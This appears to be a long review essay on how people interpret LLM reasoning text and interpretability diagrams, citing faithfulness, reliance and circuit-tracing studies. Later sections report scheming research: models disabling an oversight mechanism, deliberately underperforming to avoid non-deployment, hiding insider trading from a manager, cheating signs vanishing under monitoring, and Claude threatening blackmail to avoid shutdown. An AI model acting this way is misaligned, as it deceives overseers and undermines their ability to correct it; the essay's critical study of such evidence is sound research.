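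In interviews held in June 2024 for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, nine of 16 participants took ChatGPT's ordinary answers as somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached them. The step-by-step layout of a mathematical answer convinced some of them, and links to sources convinced others. A few participants rejected the idea, and one said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation". Technical knowledge made little difference, as the nine included four of the eight people who knew a lot about language models and five of the eight who knew less.

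### What the text does in the computation

Reasoning text becomes part of the model's input, so it can change the answer that follows. It also lets the model do more computation before answering. A model has a fixed number of layers to produce each token, but it can write down an intermediate result and use it in later steps. Models usually do better on hard problems when they write reasoning text first.

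Training that rewards only correct final answers does not require the reasoning text to be a sound argument. It makes everything in a successful output more likely, including any muddled steps. Making the text readable may take separate work. An early version of DeepSeek R1 mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning text, and according to Kambhampati and colleagues, the extra training that made it readable also made its answers somewhat less accurate.

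The same team tested whether the text has to make sense. They trained models to find paths through mazes and included a record of how a standard search algorithm had solved each maze. The algorithm follows exact rules, so the researchers could check whether a model's own record was valid. Valid records and correct paths were only loosely correlated. The researchers then paired each maze with the record for a different maze. Accuracy stayed high, dipping only when the training data mixed correct records with mismatched ones.

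Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that reasoning text may work as an addition to the prompt. If T is the task and A is the added text, the text is useful whenever

P(correct answer | T + A) > P(correct answer | T)

A can satisfy this condition without being meaningful to a person, but good working would satisfy it too. The maze experiments show that text can help small models trained for one task even when it doesn't make sense, but not that a chatbot's written calculation is irrelevant to its answer.

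The length of the text is also a poor guide to effort. A model trained on complicated mazes often produced extremely long text for mazes with no walls in the way.

### Which sentence mattered?

Researchers can test whether reasoning text is faithful by introducing something that influences the model's answer and checking whether the text mentions it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes studies in which researchers gave a model a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. The hint frequently changed the model's answer, but it appeared in the reasoning text as a reason in only 20% to 30% of cases. In the other cases, a reader would see an argument for the answer and no sign that the hint had influenced it. Models can also misdescribe how they did a calculation.

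Even if every real cause were somewhere in the text, a reader would still have to pick it out. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can. They treated each sentence as a step and measured its influence as follows:

1. They chose a target sentence in a reasoning text.
2. They deleted one earlier sentence and kept the rest.
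3. The model wrote the next sentence again, always taking the most likely token so that chance played no part.
4. Another language model rated how similar the new sentence was to the original, from 0 to 10. A rating of 2 or less meant that the deleted sentence had mattered, and 8 or more meant that it had not. The researchers set aside the cases in between.

In symbols, the target sentence sₜ depends on an earlier sentence s꜀ if and only if

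M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s꜀)

where q is the question, M gives the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The sentence just before the target is excluded, because the model would simply write it again.

The texts came from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, another Chinese model, working on 15 school arithmetic problems. In one, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how far he runs in total. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to say which of four earlier sentences would change it if removed:

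- **A:** "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- **B:** a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- **C:** "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- **D:** a remark about first understanding the components

The right answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the number. The model writes the same sentence without B, since the 60 metres is also in the question. Removing C makes it start differently, with "So first, maybe I should find". Most readers would skip C as filler, but it set the course of the next few lines.

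Eighty native English speakers with university degrees answered 50 such questions. As a hint, they saw how the changed sentence would begin, and they could earn a bonus for scoring well. On average they got 29% right, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Experience with AI, a scientific education and taking longer over a question made no difference. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed on an answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

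The average combines participants' very different scores on the two models' texts, 38% for DeepSeek R1 and 21% for Qwen3. So people could partly follow DeepSeek R1, but Qwen3's texts led them to choose the wrong sentence more often than if they had guessed.

The test also shares a weakness with saliency maps that work by removing words. In the earlier example with "mud" and "soil", deleting either word changed nothing because the other had the same effect. Sentence B may also have been redundant, since the question repeated its content. A deletion can also change the next sentence without changing the solution. In a problem about a dance class, one deletion turned "16 divided by 4" into an equivalent calculation with 0.25. Levy and colleagues showed that people cannot predict how a deletion will affect the next sentence. This is a real failure of people's mental model, but a narrower one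 than failing to understand how the language model reached its answer.

### Does the text help people judge an answer?

Most users want to know whether an answer is right, and they may be able to judge that without knowing how the model works. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow the subject but would struggle to check the answers. Each participant judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, were correct.

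The researchers defined false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

The researchers assigned 25 people at random to each of five displays. Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw the full reasoning text, a summary of it by another model, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or an explanation giving reasons both for and against it.

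| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Reasons for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' table doesn't support their conclusion, repeated by Kambhampati and colleagues, that reasoning text persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. People who saw the full text accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer, and they accepted many more right ones. False trust was highest when people saw no explanation. Only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers, by just four points.

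That small rise matches the result of a larger experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, in which 308 American adults answered hard factual questions with help from a fictitious system. Adding an explanation to the system's answers raised agreement from 67% to 78% when the system was right and from 78% to 83% when it was wrong. When the explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself, agreement was 70%. Links to sources, without an explanation, lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%. These explanations were justifications written for the user, like the "reasons for" in the table, and not the text a model produces while working out an answer.

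Showing reasons on both sides had the best result for wrong answers, but the evidence is weak. Participants made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers with each display, so a seven-point gap could easily be due to chance. Among people who said they could not solve the problem, who need the help most, false trust was slightly lower with the full reasoning text (43.9%) than with reasons on both sides (45.9%). In the earlier study of medical questions, scored arguments for and against a claim did not reduce agreement with wrong answers.

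More worryingly, participants accepted more answers but judged them less accurately when they found the full reasoning text helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. When they found the text helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

### What readers catch and what they prefer

Readers spot some faults in an explanation much more easily than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, inserted errors into explanations that OpenAI's GPT-4V had written for moral judgments about a picture and a short scenario. Each of 800 online participants read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

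| Edit to the explanation | Participants who reported an error | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

A missing step gives readers no statement to object to. Missing steps were also the most common fault in the unedited explanations the researchers examined from six models. Some readers may have noticed the gap but thought the step too obvious to state, which is often reasonable in a moral argument. People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people whose explanation had no errors.

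Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations. When the wording included phrases such as "without doubt", 40.5% of participants reported an error, compared with 50.4% when it was hedged. Their trust hardly changed. These averages seem to include explanations without errors, so part of the drop may be due to fewer false alarms. But the drop was largest for missing steps, where a confident tone would do the most harm.

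Raw reasoning text is harder to follow than these short, tidy explanations. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), 100 people each rated one of four kinds of text that accompanied answers to questions about dates and events. DeepSeek R1's own text scored about 3.4 out of 5 for how well people could follow it, while summaries of it scored about 4.5. People also found the raw text far more mentally demanding (4.65, compared with 2.87). Yet when the researchers used the texts to train smaller models, R1's raw text gave the best results in three models out of four. The texts that people found clearest, which a program had generated from the relevant facts, were among the worst for training. A company that shows a summary therefore makes the reasoning easier for users to follow, but they read another model's wording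 instead of the original.

Clearer layouts have their own problems. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats, using text from OpenAI's GPT-5. Fifty people recruited through university class announcements looked for errors that the researchers had inserted into some of the texts.

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct text | Located the inserted error | Would rely on it (1 to 5) |
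|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain sequence of steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| Reusable template, filled in | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was one of the worst for finding errors. Plain steps did best on every measure except preference, where they trailed by two people. Lim and colleagues conclude that structure can make text look more useful than it is. However, people located errors in the series of smaller problems almost as well as in plain steps, which complicates that conclusion. The percentages also rest on only a few dozen judgments per format, and for one of the three sets of questions the researchers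 inserted errors into only two of the formats. These results are too limited to support choosing a particular layout, but they are a good reason not to base the choice on which one users say they like.

### An invitation to see a mind

None of these experiments measured whether reasoning text makes people think that a model has a mind. Lack and colleagues argue that it does, and that this helps to explain why people hand decisions over to AI. Their argument has several steps:

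1. Reasoning text has the form of human deliberation, with phrases about assuming, reconsidering and concluding.
2. This form prompts users to describe the system as thinking or working something out.
3. A thing that thinks is the kind of thing to which a person can delegate a judgment.
4. People actually delegate when they also believe that the system knows better than they do. The old idea that machines are precise and objective encourages this belief.
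5. Having seen the system do well at one task, they assume it is competent at others that seem to need the same abilities.

In this account, seeing a mind in a model makes deference possible but isn't enough to cause it. We see minds in other people, but we wouldn't ask most of them to calculate a drug dose. Lack and colleagues cite a study of an earlier kind of medical AI in which some participants, shown an explanation that conflicted with known medical facts, responded that "the model must know something I don't".

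The paper reports no experiment, so its account is a hypothesis. Some of the survey evidence fits it. Reasoning text is full of remarks about the model's own thinking, which can make a chatbot seem conscious, and people who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took more of its advice. Palod and colleagues' results fit less well, since showing people the full reasoning text did not make them accept more wrong answers. A direct test would give people identical answers with and without reasoning text, then measure how much agency they attribute to the model and how much they rely on it.

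Lack and colleagues also assume that language models reproduce patterns without understanding them. Someone who thinks that models do reason, in some sense, would accept most of the five steps but deny that the second is a mistake. The practical worry applies either way, because a system that really reasons can still be wrong about a dose. Lack and colleagues recommend discouraging people from asking models to give reasons for their answers, and warning against the practice in AI training courses.

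### Why the text can still be useful for monitoring

Reasoning text can be a bad explanation for users and still carry information. Developers and safety researchers read it, or scan it with software, to catch a model that is cheating on a task or planning something harmful. Lack and colleagues accept that reasoning text may be valuable for moderation.

A monitor can detect a problem without a full explanation, as long as certain words appear more often when something is wrong. Suppose a model relies on a forbidden hint in 20 tasks, and each reasoning text has an independent 25% chance of revealing this. A user who reads one text will probably notice nothing wrong, but a monitor that checks all 20 has only a 0.75²⁰ chance, or about 0.3%, of finding no sign of the hint. When a problem is too hard for the model to solve without written working, some of the computation also has to pass through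 the text, so the text is less likely to be irrelevant to the answer.

A suspicious sentence in the reasoning text is a reason to investigate, but the absence of one does not show that the model behaved well. Summerfield and colleagues describe evidence that signs of cheating disappeared from reasoning text when developers monitored it to prevent cheating. Kambhampati and colleagues expect that further training on correct answers alone could make the text less readable, and they see some irony in researchers asking companies to preserve its readability. But those requests are consistent with the sceptics' evidence, because if readable, informative text is an accident of current training, anyone who finds it useful has reason to protect it.

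Little of this helps ordinary users, who see one conversation at a time. If the product shows only a summary of the reasoning, it may omit the one revealing sentence.

### Excerpts as evidence of intent

Most people who have read a model's reasoning text about deceiving someone have read it in a published excerpt. Such excerpts appear in research papers and news reports, and they reach policymakers. An excerpt is also an explanatory interface, because it presents a few sentences as the reason for what a model did.

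Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told a model to manage a portfolio of shares, then gave it a manager's message about poor results and a colleague's insider tip. When the model later reported to the manager, its reasoning text sometimes included the words "I can't admit to acting on insider information". That sentence easily makes readers picture someone with a guilty secret.

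Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute compare research on such "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe famously signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. The researchers, who had raised her almost as a child, wrote down her most impressive signs without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long and repeatedly begged for an orange.

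A published excerpt can mislead in similar ways. It may omit the prompt or the number of attempts in which nothing of interest happened. In a well-known study of scheming, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", said that nothing else mattered, and then let them discover that their developers wanted something different. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism. The researchers wrote that the transcripts "generally make it very clear that models understand that they are scheming". Summerfield and colleagues reply that this treats the text as a record of thought, when it is disputed whether it is one. They ask for fewer anecdotes, proper control conditions, a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and less language about what models want or believe. They do not dismiss the danger, and they give reasons to think that scheming is possible in principle.

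There is still a good case for publishing excerpts. One example is enough to show that a model can produce a plan to deceive its user, and that is worth knowing when the failure is rare but serious. An excerpt does not show how often the failure occurs, but a researcher can count cases. Actions, such as disabling an oversight mechanism, also provide evidence that does not depend on what the model wrote beforehand.

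Excerpts are most convincing when they agree with a controlled comparison. In another experiment from the same study, researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of a set of questions correctly. It scored lower than it did without that warning, and it wrote in its reasoning text that it needed to underperform. The comparison shows that the warning changed the score, and the text suggests how. Neither shows that the model would do this outside the experiment, or that it wanted anything in the way a person would.

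Unlike Washoe's trainers, researchers who study language models can run the same situation a thousand times and change one sentence. This lets them check the inferences readers draw from an excerpt. A reader who sees a sentence about hiding a trade, followed by a false report, concludes that the first led to the second. Levy and colleagues' participants were poor at this kind of judgment, even on school arithmetic. Researchers could delete the sentence about hiding the trade, let the model continue, and publish how often it still lied.

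## Pictures of what happens inside a model

Deleting a sentence of reasoning text can show that the sentence affected the answer, but not what the model computed to reach that answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study that computation directly, and some of their results reach the public as circuit diagrams, in which arrows connect boxes with names such as "Texas" and "say a capital". A diagram for the detective story might have an arrow from "mud" to "outdoor work" and another from "outdoor work" to "say gardener". Its value as evidence would depend on how researchers arrived at the boxes, arrows and names, though the two viewers might accept the diagram as the evidence they lacked.

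### How researchers make a circuit diagram

A neuron in a language model computes one number for each token. Many neurons are active on seemingly unrelated text, which makes them hard to name. Researchers have usually explained this by saying that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron has to represent several. They therefore often train a larger set of units, called features, that roughly reproduces what the neurons compute. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to one recognisable thing.

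Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a substitute with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, where the team works. People make choices at every stage:

| Stage | What the software does | What people choose |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Trains features to reproduce the work of the neurons | The type of substitute and the number of features |
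| Trace | Calculates how much each active feature contributes to others and to the output | The prompt and the output token to explain |
| Prune | Removes features and connections with little effect | How much to remove |
| Label | Collects passages in which a feature is active | What the passages have in common and what to call it |
| Group | Displays the remaining features | Which features to merge into one box |
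| Test | Suppresses or strengthens a group in the original model | Which group, how strongly and in which layers |
| Publish | Draws the simplified diagram | Which cases to show |

In the tracing stage, one feature's direct contribution to another is the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. If a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 4 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a strength of 0.5, it adds 2 to the "Texas" feature. The diagram treats the model's attention patterns as fixed, so it can't show why the model drew on one earlier word rather than another. It also contains "error nodes", which represent whatever the substitute didn't reproduce and have no interpretation.

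The testing stage matters most because researchers run the tests on the original model. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude answered "Austin". The diagram showed a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features from another prompt, Claude answered "Sacramento". They had fixed the labels and groups before seeing the results, so they could not adjust them to fit. But the labels are short and leave out details, such as that one feature in the "Texas" group responds to text about law and government in Texas.

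### Choosing the rhyme before the line

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected Claude to improvise until the last word, where features for rhyme and meaning would together produce "rabbit".

The researchers found the important activity on the token for the line break, before Claude began the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for possible endings, including "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then contributed to the final word and, through a group of features that is active before comparisons, to the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different line that led up to "habit". The intervention worked only at the line break.

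The researchers also activated "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 other poems, and Claude ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare", which suggests the feature represents something broader than its label.

Claude still produced this line one token at a time. A chart of next-word probabilities at the line break would have shown candidates for the first word, such as "His", and probably no sign of "rabbit". The team calls this planning because Claude represents possible endings in advance, and those endings affect the words before them. The result does not imply that Claude deliberates as a poet does. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. Either the substitute missed them in the rest, or Claude does not always plan.

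### Adding one way and describing another

For 36 + 59, the diagram shows two calculations running in parallel. One estimates the answer, passing through a feature labelled "add something near 36 to something near 60" to another labelled "the sum is near 92". The other works out the last digit. A feature labelled "_6 + _9" responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

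When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method is correct, but it isn't how Claude added. They traced the answer in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that Claude learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

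The arithmetic labels have firmer support than most because the researchers measured each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. But the "_6 + _9" feature also responds to text with no visible sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Replacing it with a "_9 + _9" feature changed the prediction to 1998. Someone who had seen the feature respond only to a few citations might have labelled it "journal dates".

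### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, an impression they say is hard to quantify. They say the published examples are a biased sample of successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They call the diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

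Someone who sees only the rabbit and sum examples cannot know about the failures. A well-tested diagram, like a published excerpt of reasoning text, shows that something can happen but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their method could easily miss the computation that matters in a safety audit.

### What should get a label?

Some researchers now doubt that the substitute is necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation could be described as sparsely with neurons as with trained features, and they traced circuits directly on the neurons. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the famous early examples of tangled neurons, including some of Cammarata's own. In Cammarata's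 account, neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs mostly started with one job and took on related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

Cammarata estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. Newer models and better tools explain some of the change, but so does the use of a different standard for what counts as interpretable. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how much weak activity to count and on what counts as "one thing".

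Labelling a neuron by what activates it can give a different impression of its function than labelling it by what it contributes to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, describes a neuron that is active on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These activations suggest two unrelated functions, but in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely in the output. An automatic description of when the neuron is active did not mention "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

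If they are right, diagrams could omit the substitute and avoid its errors, but someone would still have to name the parts. Those names can be tested. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, evaluate descriptions partly by how well they predict a neuron's activity. This is a stricter test than asking people whether a unit looks meaningful. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated features for interpretability on a 100-point scale. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8, and features from one set of circuits averaged 81.5. According to the paper, the choice of raters influenced these scores.

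Researchers often use another language model to label a model's units because there are millions to name. The website *Neuron Persona Library* shows how Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when the activation of each of its 442,368 neurons was raised and then lowered. In about 4% of the replies, the model claimed to be something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. Another model wrote the labels, and no human has checked them, according to the site's list of limitations.

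A newer display replaces labels with whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithfulness. The descriptions have still helped auditors, who confirmed some findings by other methods. But readers can mistake a fluent sentence for a thought even more easily than they can a label in a box.

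### "Golden Gate Bridge", "rabbit" and "panic"

Many people first learned about features from "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's chatbot released in 2024 with a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" set artificially high. It brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and even claimed to be the bridge. People tried it or laughed at examples online, and they could see that the feature affected the output. According to *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, this gave them an intuitive sense of what features can do. But the bridge was an unusually clear example. In the discussion under the forum post *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, one reader recommended Anthropic's catalogue of randomly chosen features as a better guide to the average feature.

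Anthropic's public material uses more mental language than its technical caveats would suggest. Its information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding* compares a model to the human brain, lists concepts such as "friendship" and "screwdrivers", and says researchers can partly work out what models are "thinking". The company titled its blog post about the rabbit and the sum *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* described Claude as "thinking" about rhymes and called models "mysterious synthetic brains".

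The CBS programme *60 Minutes* showed a mass audience a more frightening example. In an experiment described in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, researchers gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. Claude learned that it was about to be shut down and that Kyle, the only person who could prevent this, was having an affair. It threatened to expose him. The researchers noticed patterns of activity that they "identified as panic", and one of them, Joshua Batson, said Claude saw "an opportunity for blackmail" when it read about the affair. In the same passage, CBS News states that Claude "has no thoughts or feelings".

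A viewer has to reconcile "panic" with an absence of feelings, and the report doesn't explain how the team chose the word, what else activates the pattern or what happens when researchers suppress it. Anthropic has since defended such names, saying, according to the technology site The Decoder, that "desperate" refers to a measurable pattern with demonstrable effects on behaviour, and that refusing to use such words means missing important behaviour. The company does not treat the patterns as evidence of subjective experience. This defence is reasonable among researchers who know what the words stand for, but a television audience hears only "panic", which ordinarily means a feeling.

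### What non-experts make of the pictures

No published experiment seems to have tested what non-experts conclude from circuit diagrams with hand-written labels, such as the rabbit diagram, though a few studies have tested simpler displays of a model's internals.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, had online participants write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. Some participants saw a circular chart of predicted traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter). To score empathy, the researchers subtracted the model's average internal activity during cold replies from its average during empathetic ones. They then measured how far the activity produced by a participant's instructions pointed in the same direction. The chart increased trust but did not change how people revised their chatbots, so the extra trust is a doubtful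 benefit. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits analysed, if the internal scores are taken as correct. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that a display of internal activity helped users judge how a model's behaviour drifted during a conversation.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lets people experiment on a model themselves. Its website shows a grid of the words closest to the model's internal state at each layer. In one example, from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, a middle layer's state for "Tower" is closest to "France", with "Paris" third. The user can drag that state into a sentence about the Colosseum, and the model then places the Colosseum in Paris instead of Rome.

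A study of 61 non-experts compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer. The difference in quiz scores was inconclusive, so it is unclear whether the tools teach equally well. But 21 of the 32 people using PatchLens wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 using Transformer Explainer. The PatchLens users also found the work less mentally demanding.

In an earlier workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students, one student tested a model for gender stereotypes with the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly in several middle layers, but the model's final output was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The grid can't establish that the model formed a stereotyped answer and then suppressed it, because it shows which words a state resembles, not whether later layers use them. The student was unsure how to draw firm conclusions, and several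 others asked for a way to intervene.

### A lesson from brain scans

Psychologists have studied a similar worry about brain images. In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) gave students short articles about brain research. Some of the articles contained bad arguments, such as the claim that watching television improves math skills because watching television and doing math activate the same part of the brain. In the first experiment, 156 students rated the reasoning higher when the article came with a brain image than with a bar chart or no picture. In the second, 128 students rated it higher with a brain image than with a more abstract map of brain activity, though the difference was statistically significant only in a one-sided test. In the third, 108 students read a real BBC article, and those who saw a brain image with it agreed more than those who didn't that brain scans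 could be used as lie detectors.

The finding became popular, but later replications found a much smaller effect. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the third experiment ten times with 1,971 people. When their results were combined with the original data, the image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a 4-point scale (95% interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 in the original experiment.

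The same team found a clearer effect of words. In five replications of another study, people were more satisfied with bad explanations of psychological findings when the explanations included irrelevant neuroscience. Pooling the replications with the original study gave an increase of 0.40 points on a 7-point scale (0.23 to 0.57). Michael and colleagues suggest that a brain image may add little when an article already contains neuroscience language.

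If people respond to language models in the same way, a label such as "panic" will influence them more than the diagram around it. But the analogy is loose. These experiments measured whether people accepted claims about brains, which people already associate with minds, while a circuit diagram may affect whether they attribute a mind to software. The brain images also added no evidence to the articles, whereas a reader who becomes more convinced that Claude plans its rhymes after learning that researchers suppressed "rabbit" and got "habit" is responding to experimental evidence.

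## Whether "it predicts the next word" changes beliefs about agency, and whether it should

If words influence viewers more than pictures do, the caption on a chart of likely next words matters more than the chart. Two American universities have written opposite captions for nearly the same chart.

*What Could the Model Have Said?* is a classroom exercise from the University of Southern California. Students type "The most important thing about education is" into a website that runs a small model called TinyLlama, and the site lists the ten most likely next words with their probabilities. They can also generate a whole sentence and replace any word with an alternative, and the model then rewrites the rest of the sentence. The handout says that the software selects each word from the list, that the word is "not generated by some deeper process of understanding", and that a coherent sentence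 is "an effect of chaining, not evidence of a plan".

Columbia University's *TokenProbe* also shows the probability of each token and the alternatives to it. According to its caption, it "visualizes how language models think in real-time".

Neither caption describes anything on the screen, which shows only the probabilities. USC's remark about plans is half right. A fluent sentence doesn't prove that the model had a plan, but the "rabbit" experiment showed that a model writing one word at a time can still have one. The handout is also inconsistent, since it denies that the model "wants" to write anything but refers to alternatives "the model considered".

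Columbia's wording would not stand out among researchers. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, looked for human-like descriptions in computer science abstracts. Their software counted a sentence as human-like if "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of the system's name. Among papers that mentioned language models, the share of abstracts with at least one such sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. This measures wording, and a researcher can write that a model "learns" without believing that it learns as a person does.

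### An experiment with three videos

Chen and colleagues came closest to testing whether such descriptions change beliefs. In November 2024 they randomly assigned their 470 American participants to watch one of three videos or none. Each video lasted less than five minutes, and all three had the same narrator, similar introductions and conclusions, and a passage on how models learn from data. They differed mainly in one part:

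| Video | Main content | Picture of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Next-word prediction, attention, and drawing a word at random from the likeliest | A box |
| Tool | Tasks that models are good for, and tips for writing requests | A box |
| Companion | Models as friends that show empathy and understand people | A robot |

The companion video presented language models as "social and intelligent beings". Afterwards, participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much language models possess each of 40 mental capacities. The table compares participants who watched the companion video with everyone else.

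| Average rating | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like models are | 2.62 | 2.15 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one for physiological capacities. The companion video mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but the overall difference remained when the researchers excluded those five, so viewers had generalised from what they were told.

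The machine and tool videos did not measurably change how people rated the mental capacities of language models. People who learned about next-word prediction gave about the same ratings as people who watched no video. However, the machine video made people feel more positive about language models (4.98, compared with 4.48 without a video) and more confident that they could get models to do what they wanted (5.15, compared with 4.70). Explaining the mechanism could therefore increase public enthusiasm for language models, even when the aim is to reduce it.

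People who watched a video were also more confident in their ratings of mental capacities, averaging 4.95 compared with 4.47. This extra confidence was not a sign of accuracy, because the figure combines viewers of all three videos, including the one that compared a language model to a close friend "who truly cares about you".

### Why the machine video did not lower the ratings

Some of the ratings could hardly have fallen, because emotional capacities averaged 1.75 and physiological ones 1.12 across all groups, on a scale that starts at 1. This limit doesn't explain the result for cognitive capacities, which averaged 4.60. Prior knowledge is also an unlikely explanation, since only 28% of Americans in the Searchlight poll already believed that chatbots predict words.

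The script offers a better clue, because it explained next-word prediction but never claimed that a next-word predictor can't think. It called one stage "context understanding". It also asked viewers how they would finish the sentence "My favorite summer activity is going to the...", suggested that they had used clues such as "summer", and told them that attention in a model "works similarly". A viewer could reasonably conclude that predicting the next word takes some intelligence. USC's caption states the opposite conclusion outright, and the experiment did not test a caption of that kind.

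### What the videos did to reliance

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants, who also answered factual questions with help from the fictitious system Theta. The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but the videos made no significant difference to how often people agreed with Theta overall, which ranged from 74% to 77% across the four groups.

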